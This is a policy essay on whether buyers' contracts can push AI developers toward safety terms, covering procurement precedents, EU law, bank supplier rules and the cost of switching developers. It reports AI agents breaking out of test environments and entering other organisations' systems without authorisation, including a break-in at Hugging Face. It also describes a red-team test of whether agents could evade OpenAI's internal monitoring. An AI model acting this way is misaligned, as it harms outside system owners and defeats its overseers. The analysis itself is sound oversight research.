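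The US government tried to use its buying power this way in the mid-1980s, when American carmakers were resisting airbags. GSA, which negotiated the near-free AI offers forty years later, ordered 5,000 Ford Tempo sedans with driver's-side airbags. Ford was the only company to bid. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) paid the extra cost, about $1,050 a car or a little over $5m for the order, according to GAO's *Status of Two Department of Transportation Air Bag Projects* (1984). The supplier had to test its system before delivery, and NHTSA would judge the test data against federal safety standards.

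Elizabeth Dole, the transportation secretary, accepted the cars in February 1985. In her prepared remarks, *Delivery of Ford Airbag Cars* (Dole, 1985), she hoped that the purchase would encourage manufacturers to sell airbags to anyone who wanted them, and that private companies would buy them for their own fleets.

Some of this happened. Ford offered the system to commercial fleets on the Tempo and its sister model, the Topaz, according to the technical paper *Supplemental Driver Airbag System*. Several insurance companies bought the cars, and the Defense Department took 300. In 1987 GSA ordered another 1,500 for $12m, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Government to Buy Cars Equipped With Air Bags* (1987). A year later Chrysler announced that it would make airbags standard on six models, although its chief executive had long spoken out against them.

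The cars also performed well. Roberts (1989), in *Crash Experience of Government Sponsored Air Bag Vehicles Through March 31, 1989*, counted 167 crashes in which airbags had inflated, 126 of them in the federal Tempos and the rest in police cars that NHTSA had separately fitted with airbags. None of these crashes caused a severe or critical injury. GAO had warned that the two fleets were too small to measure how well airbags prevented injuries. It expected them to show more practical things, such as whether the industry could produce airbags, whether the airbags were reliable and whether drivers would accept them.

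But carmakers had another reason to act. On 11 July 1984, before the first Tempo arrived, Dole signed an order requiring driver's airbags or automatic seat belts in all vehicles by 1989, according to Automotive Fleet's *An Estimated 15,000 Saved by Airbags in Last 20 Years* (2004). The best argument for still crediting GSA with the spread of airbags is that the order wasn't enough by itself, because carmakers could comply with automatic belts and the order would lapse if enough states passed seat-belt laws. Experience with the federal fleet may well have helped airbags prevail over belts, but nobody can tell from this case what the purchase would have achieved without the rule.

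The airbag order is also a better precedent for paying suppliers than for threatening them. GSA showed leverage by getting something that most carmakers did not want to sell, but NHTSA paid the full extra cost. Ford also had a head start, since several key parts of the system came from an experimental programme in 1981. A government that wanted a safety evaluation from an AI developer could do the same by paying for the first one and sharing the results with every other customer.

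An AI buyer would have more trouble with the specification. NHTSA could compare Ford's test data with an existing crash standard, but no comparable standard exists for testing a model for dangerous behaviour, so a developer could satisfy a vague request with a weak test. Other terms are as easy to check as the crash data, such as a requirement to give 30 days' notice before changing the model or to store logs for two years.

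### Buyers whose regulators write part of the contract

If a regulator forbids a bank to sign a contract without a safety term, the bank can't accept a discount in place of that term, and the supplier knows this. Regulated buyers may therefore have more leverage than unregulated buyers of the same size.

The clearest example is the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. It applies to digital services in general, so it should cover AI models rented over the internet. Under Article 30, every contract must set out termination rights with minimum notice periods, and the supplier must cooperate fully with the authorities that oversee the financial firm (Advisera's *Article 30* reproduces the wording).

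The Act demands more when the service supports a critical or important function. The Art of Service, a compliance publisher, lists the extra terms:

- The firm and its regulator get unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit.
- The supplier must meet precise service targets and report problems.
- It must test its contingency plans and take part in the firm's penetration tests, in which specialists imitate a real attack.
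- The contract must contain an exit strategy with a mandatory transition period.

The recitals in *Preamble 71 To 80, Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA)* state that a firm should be able to take copies during an inspection, and that its supplier should keep providing the service during a transition.

These terms address lock-in by letting the bank find out more about its supplier and leave with less disruption. The Act goes further for suppliers that the financial system cannot easily replace. Its text, published on EUR-Lex, lets European authorities designate a supplier as critical, partly on the grounds that few alternatives exist or that customers would struggle to move their data and workloads. A lead overseer can then demand documents, inspect the supplier and recommend changes. For each day that a supplier withholds information, obstructs an inspection or fails to report on its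 remedies, the overseer can charge it up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months. This penalty does not apply to a supplier that declines a recommendation.

Suppliers have an incentive to prepare one response to such a law for all their customers. Cloudflare, which sells internet security and network services, has published *EU- Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA)*, which matches its standard enterprise terms to Article 30 clause by clause. A small insurer on those terms can use the same document as a large bank.

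OpenAI's *Data Processing Addendum* (2025), part of its standard business terms from January 2026, gives ordinary customers an audit right that few of them could have negotiated alone. A customer can use it only as far as data protection law requires, at most once a year, at its own expense, and only to confirm that OpenAI handles personal data as promised. Where the law allows, OpenAI can provide a summary of existing audit reports instead. A hospital could use this right to check how OpenAI handled its patients' data, but not to find out whether anyone had tested the model for dangerous medical advice.

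The European financial rules are broader but have a similar limit. They mainly concern security, availability and continuity, so a bank could inspect a developer's data centres thoroughly and learn little about whether the model misleads people. The bank might have more success with the service targets that the contract must contain. If a model helps decide loan applications, for instance, the bank could ask for one of those targets to be a maximum error rate.

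American banks currently have less regulatory backing of this kind. In April 2026 the three federal banking agencies replaced their 2011 guidance on models, the quantitative tools that banks use for tasks such as estimating losses. Under the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), sound practice for a bank that buys a model from an outside supplier is to understand its design, development data and performance, and to keep checking that it works. But the guidance excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving", so banks cannot rely on it when they ask AI developers for this information. It also accepts that suppliers may keep their code, data and methods secret.

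Even for the models it covers, the guidance is not enforceable. *Model Risk Management* (2026), from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), one of the three agencies, says that banks will face no supervisory criticism for departing from the guidance. The agencies do expect banks to choose suitable controls for generative AI, can still act against unsafe practices, and have separate guidance on outside suppliers. The OCC has also announced plans to ask for information about banks' use of AI. But an American bank cannot cite the model guidance to OpenAI as a rule that forbids the bank to sign a contract without test results.

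### What JPMorgan has asked its suppliers for

JPMorgan has published more of its demands than most buyers have. In April 2025 Patrick Opet, its chief information security officer, wrote to all of its software suppliers (Opet 2025, *An open letter to third-party suppliers*). Security incidents at suppliers had forced the bank to cut some of them off from its systems over the previous three years. Opet asked suppliers to give security at least as high a priority as new products, make safe settings the default, and provide continuous evidence that their controls worked instead of relying on annual compliance checks.

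Opet's letter concerns the security of software delivered over the internet and mentions AI only in passing, but later accounts have misdescribed it. Buckley (2025), in *Infrastructure for Trust*, reported that JPMorgan now required suppliers to document their training data, fairness assessments and red-team exercises, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. The letter contains none of these requirements.

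Two of Opet's remarks count against the view that competition protects buyers. Opet writes that organisations have "little choice" but to rely on a small set of leading providers. If this is true of the largest American bank, it is probably true of smaller customers too. Opet also blames the poor security on "fierce competition", saying it led providers to rush out new features. If customers choose suppliers for their features, more competition may reduce safety.

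The bank came closer to AI safety terms in February 2026. JPMorganChase's *Providers of AI systems carrying transparency obligations under national and supra-national laws* (2026) told its AI suppliers that the bank relied on them to meet its own legal duties. It asked for systems that keep records, allow human oversight, disclose AI-generated content and don't lead people to believe they are dealing with a human. A regulated buyer was passing the law's demands on to its suppliers, much as this argument predicts. However, the request is a short letter, and a supplier could receive it without agreeing to anything new.

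JPMorgan's general rules for suppliers are firmer. The changes listed in JPMorganChase's *Supplier Minimum Control Requirements* (2025) cover areas from encryption to disaster recovery, with no separate area for AI. Several of the rules would still be valuable if a frontier developer accepted them. Suppliers must tell the bank before making any change that materially affects its services, report incidents that affect its data or services, and hold their own subcontractors to the same requirements. The first rule would give the bank notice of a new version of a model.

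None of these documents records a frontier developer agreeing to model-level terms, such as access to safety evaluations or a veto over updates. The protections JPMorgan has described concern its data. Waldron told American Banker that the bank had "all the necessary assurances" about where its data goes, and that it doesn't let outside companies train models on it. Its private contracts may well contain more. Eight months after Opet asked suppliers to stop relying on annual checks, OpenAI's standard terms still limited customers to one privacy and security audit a year. JPMorgan may have signed an amendment with different terms, but Opet's request had not become the general rule at OpenAI.

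### Can smaller buyers get the same terms?

One objection is that this works only for organisations the size of JPMorgan. A 200-bed hospital can't build a portal for 200,000 people, and no developer will redesign anything to keep its account.

Small buyers can pool their requests. The city of San José started the GovAI Coalition, a group of American state and local agencies, in 2023. The coalition publishes a standard fact sheet on which vendors describe how an AI system works, what data went into it and how well it performs. A vendor can fill in the form once and give it to every agency, which removes one reason to refuse. In trade finance, an industry association's guidelines for financial institutions and their vendors (ITFA, 2025) include an example model card and an overview of requirements for AI vendors.

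Governments have started to make similar demands for schools. *Universities Need AI Infrastructure. They Don't Need AI Lock-In* (Smith, 2026) reports that education ministers at a UNESCO meeting in Paris in September 2026 called for AI systems in education that outsiders can audit and for data that schools can take with them. The ministers also favoured open-source systems and asked buyers to consider the total cost of ownership before adopting AI. Education ministries together control very large budgets, so a joint refusal to buy would put serious pressure on a developer. So far the ministers have only issued a statement, and developers can still sell to their schools without meeting its demands.

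Buyers who purchase jointly must also agree on what to ask for, which is easiest when the terms are inexpensive and widely useful. A hundred hospitals would probably all accept the same notice period, but they might disagree about which medical specialties an evaluation should cover, and each would be tempted to take a discount while the others held out.

A small organisation may have more influence over a developer through its integrator than on its own. A company that sells triage software to three hundred hospitals is a much bigger customer of the developer than any one hospital would be, and Harvey's move from one developer to three suggests that such companies can switch work between models. The hospitals then need to persuade only the integrator, which risks losing their business. This depends on the integrator sharing their priorities. It will push hard for lower prices and faster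 answers, which improve its profits, but it has less reason to press for test results unless hospitals make them a condition of buying.

European law offers small financial firms another way to use audit rights they could not afford to exercise on their own. A microenterprise can agree that an independent party, appointed by the supplier, will hold its rights of access, inspection and audit, and it can ask that party for information at any time. One inspection could then serve many customers. The weakness is that the supplier picks the inspector, so a group of small buyers would do well to ask for a say in the choice.

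## The argument that buyer pressure cannot replace safety law

The two arguments so far differ on how much leverage buyers have, but both assume that buyers would use it to make AI safer. Supporters of safety legislation doubt this because they expect buyers to bargain for their own interests, which sometimes conflict with everyone else's.

### A worthwhile safeguard that nobody buys

Economists call a cost that a deal imposes on outsiders an externality. Suppose a logistics company uses AI agents that work on the open internet. The agents' developer could add a monitor that stops them from entering computer systems without permission. The monitor would cost $2m, but it would save the logistics company $0.5m in legal costs and the owners of those other systems $5m, for a net gain of $3.5m. The logistics company will pay at most $0.5m for the monitor, so the developer doesn't build it.

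More leverage wouldn't lead the company to ask for the monitor. Even if the developer would give up $2m to keep the company as a customer, the company would rather have a $2m discount than a monitor worth $0.5m to it.

Joint buying solves only part of the problem. If one monitor could serve every customer, five such companies would together pay up to $2.5m, which would cover its cost. If the developer had to build a separate monitor for each company, the monitors would cost $10m, and the five would still pay only $2.5m. The outsiders would be willing to pay the difference, but they can't know which of them will be victims until an agent breaks into their systems.

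A law could require the monitor, or it could make the company pay for some of the damage. If the company expects to compensate outsiders for a share p of their losses, the monitor is worth $(0.5 + 5p) million to it, which exceeds the $2m cost once p is above 0.3. A company that expects to pay for a third of the damage will therefore use its leverage to insist on the monitor, which benefits the public. Liability is less useful when nobody can trace the damage to its source, or when the damage is more than the company could pay.

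Anthropic has disclosed four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Meta and OpenAI have reported testing incidents of their own. An ordinary customer's contract would probably have had no bearing on these tests, because it covers the service that the customer uses.

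One objection is that buyers are not this selfish. Hospitals care about their reputations, and many safety terms help both the buyer and the public. A triage assistant that makes fewer mistakes, for example, is good for both the hospital and its patients. A city government might count the whole $5m if the people at risk were its own residents, although the department signing the contract would still have to find $2m in its budget. The argument is therefore strongest for dangers that have little to do with the buyer's own use of the model. A hospital gains almost nothing when a model refuses to help someone design a pathogen, because its nurses never make such requests.

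### Buyers who want fewer safeguards

Some buyers would pay to have a safeguard removed. A security firm that tests its clients' defences loses working time whenever a model refuses to discuss an attack. That loss falls entirely on the firm, while the refusals mostly benefit strangers whom real attackers would otherwise have harmed. The firm therefore has a reason to ask for fewer restrictions even if it would never misuse the model. The Pentagon also wanted fewer usage limits in its dispute with Anthropic.

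In such cases lock-in can protect the public. Suppose the security firm values a less restricted model at $0.5m a year. At the higher moving cost in the earlier example of a threat to leave, the firm will complain but stay, so the developer can keep its safeguard. At the lower cost, the firm can credibly threaten to leave unless the developer relaxes the safeguard.

A developer's willingness to refuse a customer also depends on how much of its margin that customer provides. Suppose the security firm's account brings in $3m of margin. A developer that earns $300m of margin from all its customers would lose 1% of it by refusing to loosen its rules, while one that earns $6m would lose half. The smaller developer is much more likely to agree, and the security firm needs only one developer to do so.

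This is a poor argument for monopoly, though. Market power lets a developer keep a safeguard it already wants, perhaps because its founders believe in it or its lawyers fear a lawsuit, but it would also let a less careful developer drop the safeguard without losing customers. A rule that binds every developer is more dependable, because the security firm can't avoid it by switching suppliers, and a developer that refuses the firm's request doesn't lose the account to a laxer competitor.

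Buyer pressure cannot prevent a harm when that harm is what customers are paying for. On 2 December 2026, an EU ban took effect on AI systems that generate sexually explicit images of people without their consent, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) had said it would. Customers of these systems would never have pressed vendors for such a ban, and the people in the images had no leverage over the vendors.

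### What it takes to check a frontier model

A public-spirited buyer still has to find out whether a model is safe. In October 2026 METR, an AI safety research group, published *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, which describes a test of the system OpenAI uses to watch AI agents at work inside the company. According to the paper, two researchers, from METR and Redwood Research, had deep access and spent three weeks trying to find out how much of the agents' activity OpenAI was monitoring and whether an agent could get around the system.

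METR found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring system, some of them serious. It also estimated that only 75% to 94% of the traffic from OpenAI's more powerful internal agents was eligible for monitoring, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026). OpenAI said it had since fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but METR has not checked the fixes.

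The wide range of that estimate shows how hard the work is. After three weeks inside the company, specialists could not say whether the system was missing about one-sixteenth of the traffic or a quarter of it. To do this work itself, a hospital would have had to hire people with the same skills and persuade OpenAI to let them in. It would also have had to think of asking, even though these agents work for OpenAI and a gap in monitoring them might never show in a triage assistant.

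METR can't force an AI company to give it access either. It had earlier investigated how OpenAI's agents came to break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. The original plan allowed two days on OpenAI's premises. That did not produce enough data, and OpenAI invited the investigators back twice to review more and run further experiments, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation* (2026). OpenAI deserves some credit for inviting them back, but it could have declined.

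All this favours having one examiner with legal powers who works on everyone's behalf. If a thousand hospitals each commissioned the same three-week test, they would mostly learn the same things and take up a lot of OpenAI's time. But METR's monitoring test also complicates the case for law, because it was a pilot by a private research group and still produced information that few customers could have obtained.

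### Documents that European law requires

The EU's AI Act gives some buyers information that they don't have to bargain for. According to the European Commission's *Article 53*, which reproduces the rule as amended in July 2026, developers of general-purpose models must keep a technical file on how they trained and tested each model, including evaluation results, and give it to the AI Office (the part of the Commission that supervises such models) or a national authority on request.

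Companies that plan to build a model into their own systems get a separate set of documents, which must give them "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model. In the hospital's case, the integrator gets these documents, and the hospital has no direct claim to them unless it builds its own assistant on the model, which would probably make it an integrator too.

The European Commission's *Annex XII* lists the minimum contents:

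- the tasks the model is meant for and the rules on acceptable use
- its release date, licence, architecture and number of parameters
- the formats and maximum size of inputs and outputs
- the tools and instructions needed to build it into another system
- the type and origin of the data used for training and testing, and how the developer curated it

This list is closer to a specification sheet than a safety report. An integrator would learn what kind of data the developer tested the model on, but not necessarily how well it performed. The list also doesn't include incident reports or advance notice of changes. An integrator could argue that nobody can understand a model's limitations without seeing some test results. The developer could reply that the results are confidential, since the duty to inform integrators still protects trade secrets.

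Developers that have signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, also promise to keep the documents up to date. This helps integrators after a model has changed but gives them no warning beforehand.

Article 53 largely exempts models under a free and open-source licence if their developers publish the weights and information about the architecture and use. The exemption doesn't cover models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk, a category meant for the most advanced models. So if an integrator chose a smaller open-weight model to avoid forced retirements, the model's developer may owe the integrator no documents.

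### The Commission's power to inspect and fine

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. Christoph's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (2026) explains that the AI Office can demand documents, evaluate a model with access to its source code, and order a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the market. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, which owns Google, 3% would be more than €9 billion. The powers cover any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is based, and the Commission can fine a company just for refusing an information request, as The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* points out.

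The Commission can close the whole European market to a model, which gives it a much stronger outside option than a hospital that can only threaten to withdraw one account. It can use this power to negotiate. If a developer offers to address a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer legally binding and close the matter.

Deployers benefit from these powers mainly indirectly. If the Commission gets a developer to repair a model, the hospital receives the repaired model along with everyone else, and the strangers in the monitor example are safer too. But the hospital doesn't see the evidence, because Article 53 places whatever the authorities obtain under confidentiality rules. The powers also don't give the hospital logs of its own assistant. And if the Commission ordered a model off the market, every deployer that relied on it would have to pay its switching costs at a time it had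 not chosen.

The European Commission's "first tool of choice" is technical compliance dialogues, in which its staff question developers about how they assess and reduce risks, according to its help desk for the Act. The Commission says it keeps its formal powers for cases where talking is not enough, and that it has built the structures and skills to use them. Christoph was less confident in May 2026, describing the unit that oversees the riskiest models as small and the supply of qualified outside evaluators as even smaller. Christoph cites a Pour Demain report that recommended at least 160 supervisory staff by 2030. A regulator therefore faces the same knowledge problem as a hospital, but has to solve it only once for everyone.

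### The auditors promised under the White House accord

American deployers instead have a voluntary commitment from AI companies. On 29 September 2026 the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI). As Mascellino describes it, each company should control the risks of its own models, have an internal team check those controls, have an outside auditor or evaluator assess whether they work, and send the reports to an independent board committee. The accord creates no new legal requirements. President Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

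The accord originally had no deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that in December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026. They have until 31 January 2027 to put minimum internal standards for their safety controls in place, so for a month the auditors may have little to audit against. Stan adds that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Each company hires its own auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to please its client.

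For a deployer, the biggest gap is that the auditor reports to the company's board and has no duty to tell customers anything. Once a developer has paid for an audit, a buyer such as a bank could try to close this gap by asking for a summary. A developer with a good report might be pleased to share it, and a refusal would also be informative. The accord could therefore make buyers' leverage more useful, provided that the audits examine something that matters.

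### Why buyers may not want to wait for the law

Much of the law has yet to take effect, which gives people who put more faith in procurement a strong reply. The AI Act's duties on general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate or fine anyone for the first year (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The EU has also postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products, Help Net Security reports. A triage assistant could well fall into either group. A European hospital that put the Commission's model clauses into a contract in January 2027 could have its logs and stop button eleven to nineteen months before the law required them.

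Enforcement also takes time. Christoph's closest precedent is the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, which began to apply to the largest platforms in August 2023. The Commission opened a case against X within months, but none of its early cases led to a fine in the first year. Christoph still thinks the cases were worthwhile, because platforms took their duties more seriously once they saw the Commission asking questions.

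Voluntary promises can come sooner, but they depend on the people who made them. In 2023 President Biden's administration obtained safety commitments from seven companies. Some of the commitments called for outside oversight of AI systems, but the reporters O'Brien and Miller noted that they didn't specify who would do the auditing or hold the companies to account. The group grew to fifteen companies, and then Apple joined. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024) called the commitments "cornerstones of responsible AI innovation". That page is now in an archive of the previous administration's website, and in 2026 a different president was asking some of the same companies to hire auditors.

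A contract is more dependable than such a promise because a buyer can enforce it in court whoever is president. A buyer can also write the promise into its contract, requiring the developer to keep an outside auditor and share a summary of each report. If the accord lapsed, that clause would still bind the developer until the contract ended. Contracts can also be more specific. A hospital can ask for six months' notice before a model changes, whereas neither Annex XII nor the accord would give it any notice.

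These are good reasons to use procurement now, but they don't answer the objection about strangers. Buyers can require safeguards where there is no statute, but only if they want to, and the logistics company didn't want to pay for the monitor. It makes sense to rely on contracts for logs, notice and fixed versions, which mainly help the buyer, and on law for safeguards that mainly help other people. Governments are the hardest buyers to fit into this division, because they can bargain for the public but can also want fewer restrictions on themselves.

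### Facts that could decide between the positions

Much of the disagreement is about how hard it is to switch developers. If an integrator can move to another developer's model in a few weeks, lock-in can't explain why the integrator has no audit rights. That explanation is much more plausible if moving takes a year and a full round of clinical testing.

Cloud computing is a good test of whether locked-in customers can still obtain safety features, because companies built their systems around a few large suppliers long before they began renting frontier models. If those suppliers kept improving logs, audits and security for customers who could hardly leave, then lock-in weakens buyers less than the theory suggests.

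The last question is what the largest buyers have won from developers. Supporters of competition need cases in which a government or a very large company obtained a term the developer would not have offered unasked. Supporters of safety law would then ask whom the term protects. If big buyers have mostly won discounts, security for their own data and fewer limits on how they may use a model, their leverage is real but does little for the public.

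## How costly it is to change frontier models

Switching costs matter only if a buyer has another developer worth switching to. In 2026, three American developers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, lead the market, and a few others come close. How hard it is to switch between them depends heavily on how the buyer uses the model, and most public data covers the customers who find switching easiest.

### How many developers there are to choose from

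In mid-July 2026, experts estimated that Chinese models were six to twelve months behind the leading American ones, according to Michigan Public's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models* (2026). A day later, the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, reports that Kimi K3 came third on the Intelligence Index, a set of tests of reasoning, coding and knowledge, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Running all the tests cost $2,437 with Kimi K3 and $5,631 with Fable 5, though Kimi K3 was less than half as fast.

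Within days Moonshot had to stop taking new subscribers because it had too few computers to serve them. Buyers can switch to a rival model only if someone has the capacity to run it. Moonshot planned to publish the weights, which would let other companies host the model, but few can easily run one with 2.8 trillion parameters.

Spending is more concentrated than the test scores suggest. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google together receive 88% to 89% of what companies spend on language models, according to Costa. The most detailed figures come from Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, which put Anthropic at 40% of the market in 2025, OpenAI at 27% and Google at 21%. Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in OpenAI, found OpenAI's models in live use at 78% of the large companies it surveyed and Anthropic's at 44%. Each investor's survey ranks its own company first, but both could be right, since Anthropic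 may have fewer customers who each spend more. Costa also cites an independent panel of about 1,000 companies, in which roughly 85% used OpenAI and 55% used Anthropic.

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which adds up the squares of the suppliers' percentage shares. A monopoly scores 10,000 and four equal suppliers score 2,500. Menlo's shares give about 2,800. The choice can be narrower for any one job. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, calculated the index separately for different uses on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes customers' requests on to hundreds of models. Programming, health and marketing each scored between 3,000 and 5,000, which is what two or three equal suppliers would produce. (Two of the authors work at Microsoft and one at Amazon.)

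Menlo's figures also show OpenAI's share falling from 50% to 27% in two years, but this could have happened without any customers leaving, because total spending grew so much. Menlo put companies' spending on generative AI at $1.7 billion in 2023 and $37 billion in 2025. Even if spending had only tripled, a developer whose share fell that far would have earned 62% more than before.

### What customers do when switching takes one line of code

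*Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) tracked daily use of 249 models on OpenRouter from January to April 2025 and examined the release of three new ones. Customers adopted the new models quickly, and use levelled off within a few weeks. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet dropped, while use of competitors' models hardly changed. Most of the customers who switched seem to have moved from one Anthropic model to another, which put no pressure on Anthropic.

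Fradkin also found that four popular apps each used a mix of models, and described this as multi-homing, the use of several suppliers at once. But two of the four, Cline and Roo Code, are programming tools whose users choose the model. Such an app would show a mix even if half its users always chose Claude and half always chose Gemini, so the finding doesn't show that any one buyer could replace its main supplier.

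OpenRouter's customers are also unusual. They can change models by editing one line of code, they pay posted prices, and many presumably signed up to be able to switch. Large companies with negotiated contracts are absent. Data from OpenRouter therefore probably understate switching costs for AI customers as a whole.

Even so, OpenRouter gives a good idea of how fast customers can switch models when little stands in the way. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, followed 62 frontier model versions using data through October 2026. The typical version lost half its share of revenue within twelve weeks of its launch period and kept about 4% of that share after a year. Newer models from other developers took roughly four-fifths of the lost share. When better alternatives appeared, customers made half of their eventual adjustment in five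 and a half weeks.

A model version can lose share even if few customers move existing work off it. OpenRouter's revenue grew about twelvefold during a typical version's first year, and the median version still on sale after a year earned only 8% less than at the start. Customers could have left their existing work on the old model and sent new work elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues show that versions also lost share within individual apps, so the decline wasn't simply due to old apps dying off. But those apps were growing too, so they may also have kept existing work on the old model.

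### Do high prices show that customers are stuck?

Taboga cites usage data from OpenRouter as evidence of switching costs. Closed models, whose weights the developer keeps secret, accounted for about 80% of the text that OpenRouter processed in mid-2025, although they cost around six times as much as open ones. Taboga took these figures from MIT Sloan's summary of Nagle and Yue's *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (2025).

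Nagle and Yue compared closed and open models week by week through the summer of 2025 and found that many closed models had an open competitor that was both cheaper and better on a benchmark. Qwen 235B, for example, beat OpenAI's GPT-4.1 by 75% to 67% on a test of graduate-level science and cost $0.18 per million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), compared with $2.00 for GPT-4.1. Customers still used GPT-4.1 far more. If they had switched in every such case, average prices would have fallen by about 70%.

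Nagle and Yue list switching costs as only one of ten explanations, which they say they cannot separate. Benchmarks may miss qualities that matter in practice, such as safety and style. A large developer gives the customer someone to hold liable. Some customers distrust Chinese models, and others haven't noticed that better ones exist. OpenRouter's users are also unlikely to be trapped by switching costs. To change models, they still have to adapt prompts and repeat tests, but they don't have to negotiate a contract or rewrite an interface. The premium probably reflects quality, trust and habit more than lock-in.

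Closed models from the four leading American developers also lost market share quickly, falling from 62% of OpenRouter's tokens in January 2026 to 23% by July, as Taboga himself points out. Tunguz, an investor, put open-weight models at 69% of June's classifiable tokens. Switching costs high enough to justify paying six times the price are unlikely to have disappeared in half a year.

Most of the change again came from growth, as the four developers' traffic nearly tripled between January and July while total traffic rose almost eightfold. Token counts also overstate the importance of cheap bulk work. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, found that closed models kept the more valuable tasks, and that a 10% lower price went with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use.

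### Adding a developer and dropping one

Surveys cover the large companies that OpenRouter misses. Costa reports that 11% of teams switched developers in a year, while 66% upgraded to a newer model from their existing developer. Over roughly the same period, the share of very large companies using three or more model families rose from 68% to 81%. Costa infers that companies usually add a developer rather than replace one.

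The first two figures come from Menlo, which surveyed 150 technical leaders in July 2025 and about 500 American decision-makers that November. The rise from 68% to 81% comes from Andreessen Horowitz, whose January 2026 survey had 100 respondents. The survey counts models that a company was only testing, even briefly. If about 100 people also answered the earlier survey, the 13-point rise has a margin of error of about 12 points.

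The 11% is also hard to interpret because a low number could mean either that leaving was too expensive or that teams were content to stay because their developer kept releasing better models. A more useful survey would record how many teams wanted to leave and what stopped them.

Demirer and colleagues used records of companies' model use on Microsoft's Azure cloud. In mid-2025, slightly more than half of the companies used a single model in a given month. Most of the rest sent over 90% of their work to one model, which suggests that they were experimenting with the others. But Azure sold mainly OpenAI's models at the time, so a company that also used Claude through Amazon would look more dependent on a single model than it was.

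Adding a second AI developer can cost a company much less than leaving its first. Suppose a company runs twenty applications on Claude, and moving each one would cost $100,000 in rewriting and testing. It then builds a twenty-first application on Gemini. It would have had to build and test that application anyway, so using a second developer adds only the cost of another security review and data agreement, say $50,000. Leaving Anthropic would still cost $2m. A survey would count the company as using two developers, but the company's threat to leave Anthropic would be no more credible than before.

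A company that has already built twenty applications on Claude has some leverage when it plans another, because Anthropic would like that business too. If the company wants incident reports for all twenty, it could make them a condition of building the next application on Claude.

### What has become harder to move, and what has become easier

Encrypted agent state makes it harder for customers to switch developers. Like OpenAI, Anthropic and Google encrypt the reasoning they return to customers, according to *How Frontier Labs Are Building Subtle Developer Lock-In*. This state is valuable because keeping it can improve a model's performance. When OpenAI let GPT-5.6 Sol keep its hidden reasoning between turns and compress long histories, the model's score on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output.

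A departing customer loses less than those scores imply. It loses only what the old agent had accumulated by the day of the move, because the new developer's model will build up reasoning of its own. If a triage assistant's conversations last ten minutes, the integrator can let open ones finish and start new ones on the new model. The loss is larger for an agent that has spent a year learning about a company's customers, particularly if its memories sit inside the developer's service, where the company cannot easily search or export them. Keeping a separate plain-text record from the beginning avoids much of this loss.

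Companies that use coding agents have more to rebuild when they change models. Taboga lists permissions, links to the systems that test and release software, and libraries of prompts tuned to one model. Shared standards reduce some of this work. The Model Context Protocol, for instance, gives models from different developers a common way to connect to outside tools and data. A buyer that changes models can keep its connectors to these tools, but may have to set up the log-ins and access rules again.

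Buyers using open-weight models can change supplier without changing model. Demirer and colleagues counted 90 companies hosting models on OpenRouter in late 2025, up from 27 at the start of the year, and more than 20 of them offered some of the same open models. A buyer that switches hosts should still run a few checks, because hosts sometimes save money by reducing how much text a model can take in or the precision of its calculations.

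Sobrado (2026), in *AI Just Broke Vendor Lock-in*, argues that AI now does the tedious work of changing software suppliers, so buyers can negotiate harder. This is surely right about connectors and probably right about prompts, which a coding agent can rewrite and test on saved cases overnight. But an agent can't sign a data agreement or take responsibility for declaring a new triage assistant safe. As the engineering gets cheaper, validation makes up a larger share of the cost of switching.

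Whether switching costs lock in a buyer depends on how much the buyer spends. Zhang and colleagues suggest that high-volume customers recover the cost of switching within weeks, while low-volume customers may never recover it. Suppose validating a new model costs $200,000 and the new model is 90% cheaper to run. A company spending $1m a month would recover the cost in about a week. A hospital spending $5,000 a month would need about 44 months, and its old model would almost certainly have been withdrawn by then.

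### When the developer retires the old model

Zhang and colleagues collected retirement dates for 141 model versions. The median version stayed available for 16 months, with medians ranging from 10 months at Google to 18 at OpenAI. Developers typically gave notice 11 months after release. A hospital that starts testing a model on its release date and takes six months therefore gets about ten months of use, and learns about five months into that use that it has to start testing a replacement.

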